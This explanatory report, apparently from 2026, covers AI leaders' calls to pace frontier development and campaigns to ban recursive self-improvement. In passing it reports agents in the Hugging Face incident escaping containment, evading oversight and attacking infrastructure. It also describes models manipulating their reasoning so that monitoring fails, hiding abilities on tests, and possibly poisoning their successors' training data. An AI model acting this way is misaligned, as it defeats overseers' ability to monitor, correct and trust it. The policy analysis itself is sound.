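Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning to check them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself unsupervised, as it wanted to. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. He thinks researchers may find ways around these problems. For now, though,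 by his account the check becomes less reliable as the models become more capable, which is a more specific reason to slow down than the general fear of machines smarter than people.

Pachocki accepts one argument for speed, that other people's AI systems will be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure and defenders will need powerful, aligned AI of their own to protect it. He writes of a "narrow window" in which the best available models can still help to secure critical systems. A company that slowed down alone might leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. But he says this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

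He proposes that companies direct increasingly automated research towards alignment and monitoring while finding ways to keep people involved, and that they coordinate to slow development when confidence in those measures falls behind. He wants the safety policies that companies now write for themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to become mandatory conditions for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until shared conditions exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

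Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he gives no threshold, so the company would decide when that is necessary. It had withheld scaling at least once, when it put a large training run on hold after the Hugging Face incident.

Pachocki says OpenAI focuses its research on self-improvement, despite his worries about it, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He says the company could make its models better at mathematical research but gives this low priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. He stresses that he is not claiming faster AI research is the right choice for the world. He would like everyone to slow down but does not want OpenAI to fall behind in the meantime, the same dilemma the employees described in July.

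It is also unclear how OpenAI would keep people involved once it no longer needs them. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful research tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention. People are involved today largely because the agents get stuck without them. If the agents improved, a company that wanted to keep people involved would have to deliberately accept slower work.

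### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, six days after Pachocki, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two developments had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thinks companies must pursue this ability very carefully, "if at all".

The other was the Hugging Face incident. It did little harm, but Amodei argues that a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also warns against treating the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe ones have happened across the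 industry, including at Anthropic.

Under pacing as Amodei describes it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He says this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and could start on its successor in April. Under a halt, it would not start until someone lifted the halt. Under pacing, it might spend April to July finding and fixing faults in the first model, get the evaluators' confirmation, and then start. The delay would depend on how the safety work went, so a company that solved its problems quickly would lose little time.

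He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that today's models are useful for this research because they already show what can go wrong. He also says society needs time to debate how it wants to use AI.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines training methods as well as finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
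- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

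Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. For coordination among companies, Amodei wants a narrow waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors can legally hold safety talks. Governments would have to permit these talks but would not need to take part.

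Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification because they make it possible to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. They do not slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from METR's October assessment, and if embedded evaluators work on similar terms, the public will learn less from them than their right to publish suggests.

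Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, calls Anthropic's unilateral measures modest, but the first of their kind from an AI company. "Modest" is a fair description, but the claim that they were the first is harder to defend because OpenAI had already unilaterally paused a large training run. Critics also question Amodei's motives, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when he called for a slowdown.

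### What changed between June and September

Three months earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, but not for a slowdown. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass a qualified outside body's tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to those four risks and to guard against political favouritism.

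Even this was a tougher position than Anthropic had held before, when it mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have targeted the wrong ones. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policies, where he thought minor requirements could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. By June he considered the risks clear enough to test for. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes its legislative framework, also calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient". It opposes any federal law that would override state AI safety laws without being at least as strong as the framework.

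In June, Amodei said stricter measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. But he added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

The biggest change by September was the stage at which a check would apply. The June proposal included automated research among the risks to test for, but its sanction applied to release, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The September plan would apply earlier, to training itself and to how quickly companies move from one model to the next. Automated research also became more prominent in Amodei's reasoning. In June he listed it as one of four hazards and described it mainly as something that would speed up the others. By September it was one of his two reasons for slowing all frontier development.

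Anthropic kept the rest of its June proposals. On the day the September essay was published, its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, again asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei had argued in June that democracies should share chips among themselves, deny them to others and draw more countries into their coalition by making membership attractive. In September he also proposed trying to negotiate with authoritarian governments.

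Amodei's position changed in stages over the year. In January, according to Puel, he considered it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI development, since autocracies would continue if democracies held back. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a June blog post in which Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that companies elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it. In July, Amodei signed a request for the tools that such a slowdown would need. In September, he asked companies to slow down without waiting for those conditions to be met, although two of his three steps still require other people's agreement.

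By his second essay in November, Dario Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators as well as a speed limit (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### How other company heads replied

Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Constantin reports that Altman praised the idea of embedded evaluators, committed OpenAI to admitting them too, and said details would follow. This matched the only commitment Anthropic had made. Altman added that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, which Pachocki's essay supports. His post did not address the antitrust waiver, a limit on the rate of progress, or talks with authoritarian governments.

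Altman came closer to endorsing coordination in an interview that day. According to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), he said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a joint plan might come soon. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing more capable AI responsibly.

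Altman's message to his staff was more cautious. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools. The company had also delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The training run that OpenAI put on hold is better evidence that it is slowing development than the Astra delay, because a company can delay a launch and still use the model internally.

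Musk replied, "Dario is right." Gibson reports that he followed this with reminders of his own past warnings, including his view that AI which matches human abilities across the board is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. He founded xAI despite that view. In his reply, he did not say which of Amodei's steps he supported, and he did not offer evaluators or a slower pace at his own company. Berkowitz notes that Musk also has a commercial tie to Amodei, because Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres.

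*‘All Together Now’ in AI*, by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed by that Saturday night. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, had already named him in her comment among the AI leaders who publicly supported "the ability to slow down". This is the weaker position, in which a company wants the option to slow down but does not yet call for its use. Sekhon's comment looks forward to the benefits of an intelligence explosion, which suggests that at least one senior colleague of Hassabis sees pacing the same way.

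Parekh also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who said yes. Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed a slowdown. Nvidia could lose sales in a slowdown because it supplies much of the hardware for AI development, though that doesn't make Huang wrong.

By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some training. Anthropic's move went beyond its September promise, which covered only the evaluators. Each company decided this for itself and can reverse the decision. The table shows what the leaders asked for and what they offered at the time.

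| Who | What they would limit | By whose authority | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, July | The pace of automated AI development, if the need arises | An international effort with US support | Nothing |
| Amodei, June | The release of models that fail safety tests | US federal law | Money to support the proposed legislation |
| Pachocki, September 6 | Training that outruns confidence in its safety | The companies at first, then mandatory safety conditions | OpenAI withholds scaling "as needed", by its own judgement |
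| Amodei, September 12 | The rate at which frontier capabilities grow | Agreements among companies, with government permission, then among governments | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Altman, September 12 | The pace of the frontier, with no measure given | A possible joint plan among companies | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Musk, September 12 | Not specified beyond agreeing with Amodei | Not specified | Nothing in his reply |

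## Why do others want self-improving AI prohibited?

Pacing would let companies keep building stronger models, but more slowly. Campaigners for a prohibition think this is too weak, because nobody knows how to control AI that far exceeds human abilities, and slower development would still produce it. Some want to ban superintelligence itself, while others want to stop AI systems from building their successors, which they see as the fastest way to reach superintelligence. Amodei accepts more of this argument than the public dispute suggests, but he believes companies can solve the control problem while development continues.

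### The 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls in one sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

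The ban would end only once scientists agreed that they could build superintelligence safely and the public wanted it built. The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. The ban would not cover today's AI systems or stronger ones that fall short of superintelligence, and the text does not mention self-improvement.

Some signatories see the ban as a step toward superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Bengio said that advancing safely requires learning how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people" and giving the public a stronger say. Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed because the risk of everyone dying should be very low, though not necessarily zero, before superintelligence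 is built.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He thinks the ban would lead to a single sanctioned institution building superintelligence under government control, which he considers the worst way to do it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Bengio's wording suggests that the proof could come from the design. Regulators approve nuclear reactors on that basis before construction starts, but they can rely on well-understood physics, and AI has no comparable theory yet.

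### From superintelligence to self-improvement

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME on September 23, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". OpenAI had used the phrase "warning shot" for the Hugging Face incident four weeks earlier. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), an earlier TIME essay, explains the urgency by saying that no one knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any human and that many experts expect such AI within five years.

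That essay presents the ozone hole as a threat the world stopped by acting together quickly. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Campaigners could reply that narrower AI tools are a substitute for superintelligence, but companies that want superintelligence may not accept them.

ControlAI wants national bans first and then a treaty. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain and would monitor and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the group's legislation in Parliament as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

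The Future of Life Institute now also targets the process that could produce superintelligence. In *We must pressure AI companies* on September 28, its policy director, Brakel (2026), called on-site inspectors an excellent first step. But he wanted countries to press companies to "immediately limit" recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. He did not say how much automation would be acceptable in the meantime.

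By November the demand was stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. The announcement quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and push for laws that bind its competitors too. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while advertising it to investors as a competitive advantage.

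Amodei acknowledges part of this in his second essay. He writes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also accelerates the field, and that the company has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks gaining influence by leading the field is a poor trade, because it comes with a race to superintelligence and even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

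A broader coalition made a more moderate request during the UN General Assembly. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on September 24 with the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the policy nonprofit The Future Society, urges governments to limit self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The signatories want:

- clear rules on liability, and an independent authority to which developers must show that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use only internally
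- auditors who choose what to test and can publish their findings independently
- prompt public reporting of serious incidents, and the means for an international response, including shutdown.

By September 28, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. They included the Future of Life Institute, the research group FAR.AI, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and Steve Omohundro, who wrote some of the early work on why AI systems might resist human control.

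The signatories describe what they want to limit only as "AI that improves itself" and leave the threshold to governments. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and the signatories want governments to turn these into a common limit that outsiders can verify. Companies could hardly call such a threshold unreasonable, since it would be based on their own limits, but it may be hard to verify. Even METR's estimate from inside Anthropic was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

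### The argument and where people disagree

The case for prohibition has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI systems that are much smarter than people.
2. If such systems build their own successors, people lose the point at which they could notice a fault and stop.
3. A clear warning may come too late, or never.
4. The line therefore has to lie before AI research is fully automated.

Amodei mainly disputes the first step. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states that no method exists to contain or control such a system. Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He thinks that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that this does not show they will work on far more capable ones.

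The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about how long it would take to solve alignment. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them, and expects that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The Hugging Face incident shows that current methods can fail on weaker systems, but it doesn't show how long better ones would take to develop.

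Amodei and the campaigners largely agree on the second step. The campaign Ban RSI rallied outside Anthropic's offices on November 19, the day the company's shares began trading. It warns that if AI systems ran their own development, nobody would know whether they were safe, and progress would be too fast for anyone to fix problems. Amodei thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI systems build successor after successor without human intervention or understanding.

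Sceptics question whether such a loop exists. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls self-improvement a speculative concept and asks what the "self" in it is. The question is reasonable because a model that writes training code does not change itself. People use the code to train a different model. As long as training a new model takes weeks or months, they also have regular opportunities to stop. They lose these only if they let the AI systems decide whether to continue, or if large gains start to come without new training runs.

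*Warning shots for AI existential risk* supports the third step. It examines what a warning would need in order to work. For example, the event has to happen, and early enough for people to react. After considering AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the paper finds it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence. It came early, did little damage and led OpenAI to pause some training, so a useful warning is possible. But four months later, Amodei was still only proposing a law.

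Ban RSI defends the fourth step on the grounds that nobody knows where superhuman AI begins, so a plan to stop just short of it could easily go past it. Amodei also wants a limit that takes effect before full automation, but his is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. He has committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

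Critics argue that these delays are too short. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day delays total 84 days, so on that assumption the promise would delay catastrophe by less than three months. Amodei wants the time for safety work, which the calculation leaves out, but 14 days is very little time for such work.

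Lifland's estimates come from a model of AI progress and are highly uncertain. A 60–90 day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The effect is small partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Lifland still considers waiting periods promising and wants longer ones.

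### Amodei's reply to calls for a stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. In his September essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, a long ban would also cause deaths by delaying cures.

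The argument depends heavily on the third reason, since neither the benefits nor a lead over China would be worth much if the system escaped control. Amodei accepts this, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

Lifland answers the first reason by proposing a temporary pause. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would restart development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei also wants talks with China, but the two disagree about whether a pause should come first.

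Other supporters of a ban think rivals would hold back out of self-interest. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless state might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of wealth and power. But it argues that building superintelligence would be global suicide, which no government would choose if it understood the danger. This argument works only if rival governments also come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

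### Where would a ban begin?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding assistant to speed up the software that feeds data to the company's chips. The next training run finishes a day sooner, and the company spends the extra day improving the model. AI has helped build better AI, but few people would call this a loss of control. A ban that covered such work would outlaw everyday practice at every leading company, while a ban that exempted all coding help would let a company automate its research one small task at a time.

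Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, the self-improvement loop runs without people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a system becoming capable of making itself "meaningfully more capable" and then using the improved version to make further improvements. This definition excludes a single bug fix but doesn't specify how much improvement is meaningful or how much of the work people may still do.

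A ban on superintelligence avoids this problem because it applies to the result, however it was reached. But the result may be recognisable only when it is too late. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped oversight for days but did not upend international stability, so they would probably not qualify, and a system that did qualify could be very hard to ban.

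Lawmakers can deal with this by adding earlier warning signs. MeriTalk reports that the US bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on September 3 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI's agents showed they could carry out such cyberattacks, so this provision would already affect existing systems.

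The Ban RSI campaign proposes the most concrete limit on self-improvement. It would prohibit large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's for AI research, though engineers could keep their current AI assistants. The campaign suggests measuring power by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and by its cost. Cost matters because a cheaper model lets a company run more artificial researchers.

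| Proposal | What it would restrict | Use of today's coding assistants | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 superintelligence statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Allowed | Places no limit on the steps before it |
| ControlAI | AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation" | Allowed, unless the law restricts it as a precursor | No agreed test of such power |
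| *Statement on RSI 2026* | Self-improvement beyond a common threshold | Depends on the threshold | Governments would still have to set it |
| Ban RSI | Use of AI stronger than today's for AI research | Allowed | Measuring strength and defining AI research |

Ban RSI's line has weaknesses too. The campaign recognises that a company could train a model to hide its abilities on the tests. It would also let companies use stronger models for safety research that clearly does not make AI more powerful, but such research is hard to separate from work that does. For example, training models on human feedback began largely as a way to make them follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

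This ban is milder than pacing in one respect, because it aims only to prevent AI progress from accelerating further. Ban RSI expects progress to continue at its "current brisk pace", which at Anthropic already includes the doubling that METR estimated. The campaign calls its ban a bare minimum and would prefer a full, coordinated pause.

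## Do the arguments for slowing down hold?

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban rely largely on the same four arguments. They say slower development would give researchers time to make AI safe, keep people able to check the work, let society build defences, and stop any company or state from getting too far ahead. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has shown publicly how much a year of delay would improve safety. Opponents reply that a slowdown would postpone great benefits or let China take the lead, and several of them see no danger.

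### Time for alignment research

Amodei compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expects a lot from an extra year or two. He presents this as a belief and gives no data.

His comparison suggests an objection. If the models of 2023 offered too little to study, then alignment research has since benefited from stronger models as well as from the extra three years. A company could conclude that the quickest way to learn about alignment is to build the next model. To answer this, supporters of a delay have to show that researchers still have much to learn from today's models, and that the lessons will apply to stronger ones.

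There is some evidence that researchers can still learn more from today's models. OpenAI estimates that instructions and controls it already had would make the models in the Hugging Face incident far less likely to attack infrastructure. If that is right, a company can make a model much safer by applying known methods, which takes staff time but doesn't require a stronger model. However, a year of work on one model may be only partly useful for the next. Pachocki reported that reading a model's reasoning becomes a less reliable check as models improve, and Chan and colleagues note that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

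Stronger models can also do some of the safety research. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 study in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. If such help keeps improving, a month of safety research in 2027 could achieve as much as several months in 2026, and a company that stopped too early would delay the period when safety research is most productive.

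In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity takes both effects into account. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the systems they build next will not destroy humanity. Automated alignment research helps a lot because it gets more done in the time available. This suggests slowing down when AI systems are strong enough to do useful safety research but still weak enough to control. However, nobody can be sure of recognising that point, and a company that doesn't want to slow down can always argue that AI hasn't reached it yet.

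A company could test the claim about time directly by keeping a model for six months, letting researchers work on it, and measuring how much less often it misbehaves in situations they had not prepared for. It could then compare that improvement with the change in misbehavior when it moves to the next model. Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short for this test.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the July statement, has listed what he would do with slower development. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the list. It includes:

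- much better interpretability, which means understanding what happens inside a model
- independent auditors with plenty of practice in examining AI companies
- a better science of how AI systems come to behave as they do, with detailed investigations of individual incidents
- stronger means of controlling systems that misbehave
- automating alignment research and applying a great deal of AI labour to it
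- preparing society for biological threats.

Some kinds of safety work depend more on calendar time than others. Auditors get better by doing audits, and preparing for a pandemic means building and stockpiling things, so both would benefit from a delay even if models did not improve. Automated alignment research improves mainly with better models. Interpretability falls in between, since researchers can learn a lot from an existing model but may have to adapt their tools for the next one.

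The companies had accepted before 2026 that safety work sometimes needs more time. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded them of this in an August letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling whenever it outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, until strong safeguards were in place. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI invoked that threshold for its Astra model, locked the model down and took extra precautions, but had no interest in an extended pause. The companies have reserved the right to decide how much time safety work gets.

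### Keeping people able to check the work

People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice mistakes, and Chan and colleagues expect that they will also lose the expertise to recognise those mistakes. For example, an engineer who hasn't written training code for two years may approve a faulty change because it looks like the hundred before it.

Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. For example, a system that selects training data might leave out examples that teach a model to admit its errors. The next model would hide errors more often. If that model selected the data for the one after, people would have to look two generations back for the cause of a fault. The Hugging Face incident, which the paper uses as an illustration, shows agents escaping containment but does not show a system corrupting its successor,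 and that part of the argument is still theoretical.

Chan and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to have AI systems reliably oversee each other, even though these systems can read far more code than people can and don't get bored. Evidence from 2026 supports them. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident called their own AI assistants "often-unreliable", and in Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias would be a poor judge of a similar model's research.

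However, slowing down does not by itself keep people involved. If a company takes four years instead of two to hand all its research to AI systems, its staff still lose the same skills, only later. The worry about lost expertise is therefore a better argument for requiring people to keep making certain decisions than for slowing down.

Speed matters because checks take time. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, argues in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that human slowness used to create automatic "buffers" between models, which gave researchers time to study new abilities and design tests. Once AI research is fully automated, Hammond expects a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. Such a leap now takes three to six months. His forecast is hard to reconcile with training runs that last for months,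 but a much smaller acceleration would cause the same problem. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If a leap took two weeks, the company would be five generations further on by the time the evaluators finished.

### Time for society to build defences

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time.

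Suppose AI cuts the time needed to design a pathogen or a vaccine from a year to a week, while making and distributing the vaccine still takes six months. The vaccine would arrive about six months after an outbreak instead of eighteen, which would help defenders too. But attackers would no longer need a year of preparation, during which police might have caught them or a government might have built up its defences. Governments would need to have those defences in place beforehand. A slowdown would give them time to build the defences, but would help only if they used that time.

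The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, because AI can speed up both. For example, AI can find a flaw and write the repair within an hour, but a hospital with old equipment and two technicians may take months to install it.

A slowdown could hurt defenders if it applied only to the leading companies. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally strong tools. If the leading companies paused for four months while others continued, the gap would disappear. Hammond already describes a narrow window to prepare for open-weight models with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

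The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that models able to help with biological weapons could come before adequate safeguards against misuse. Delaying all AI development would allow more time for safeguards but would not otherwise change that order. Holding back dangerous biological abilities while allowing work on vaccines would address the problem more directly.

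Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how to use AI. This is hard to object to, but people can disagree about a technology indefinitely, so it is unclear how long the debate would take.

### Checks on power

Chan and colleagues write that courts, parliaments, rival companies and foreign armies restrain the powerful only as long as nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They fear that an intelligence explosion would end that condition. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its important functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power, whereas a general planning a coup today needs soldiers who will obey.

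When AI progresses faster, a lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage. If AI were improving at ten times its present rate, a company four months ahead would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Rivals who expected this might attack or threaten to attack first, which Chan and colleagues count as a separate danger.

There are reasons to expect less concentration. AI might exceed people in mathematics and hacking long before it exceeds them in general. Even generally superhuman systems would have to wait for experiments, materials and permits. Chan and colleagues mention both points and add that the spread of technology could preserve existing checks. The four-month gap between open and closed models is encouraging, though faster progress at the frontier could make each of those months more valuable.

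Whether a slowdown protects these checks depends on who slows down. If the leading developers do, others catch up and power spreads. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it preferred. Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, accepts that it gives some group the means to steer AI development, and that there are reasons to worry about this. He thinks the alternative is worse, because the liberal order would not survive if one company got far ahead of its rivals using AI systems that nobody can steer.

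### Delayed cures and growth

Supporters of a slowdown expect large benefits from AI, so by their own assumptions a delay would do harm. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new kinds of manufacturing forward by years or decades. If they and Amodei are right about cures, a one-year delay would mean that some people die of diseases that could otherwise have been cured in time.

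Slowing down would also hurt investors. AI stocks fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Martin notes that spending on AI infrastructure may account for as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a decision by the leading companies that hurt their business would probably affect the whole economy.

Amodei replies that most of the value in existing AI is still unused. On September 15, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, he estimated that 5–10% of the potential was in use, according to 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, a report from the Korean news site iNews24. Businesses could keep adopting AI for years while the frontier moved more slowly. This is a good answer for office software and customer service, but a weaker one for diseases that existing models cannot help to cure. However, medicine also depends on slow clinical trials, and if the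 capacity to run them is what limits new treatments, a year's delay in AI would postpone cures by less than a year.

The harm a slowdown would do also depends on what it is compared with. Dean Ball, who criticised the proposed ban on superintelligence but signed the July statement, says the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is today. Daniel Eth, another of Chan's co-authors, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. On this view, patients would lose only the extra benefits of an intelligence explosion, and would still get new treatments sooner than at the present rate. But some of the proposals go further. A company that waits months before training its next model may well make slower progress than it does today.

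### Other developers, China and the end of a pause

Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology can be invented, someone eventually will invent it. This is a strong objection to stopping forever but a weaker one to a delay, because researchers gain two years if a dangerous system arrives in 2030 instead of 2028, even if its arrival is certain. Martin makes a similar point when he explains that companies talk of pacing rather than an indefinite pause because they hope for just enough delay to get the safeguards right in time. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further and argues that stopping unilaterally is rational when the danger is great enough, partly because doing so makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

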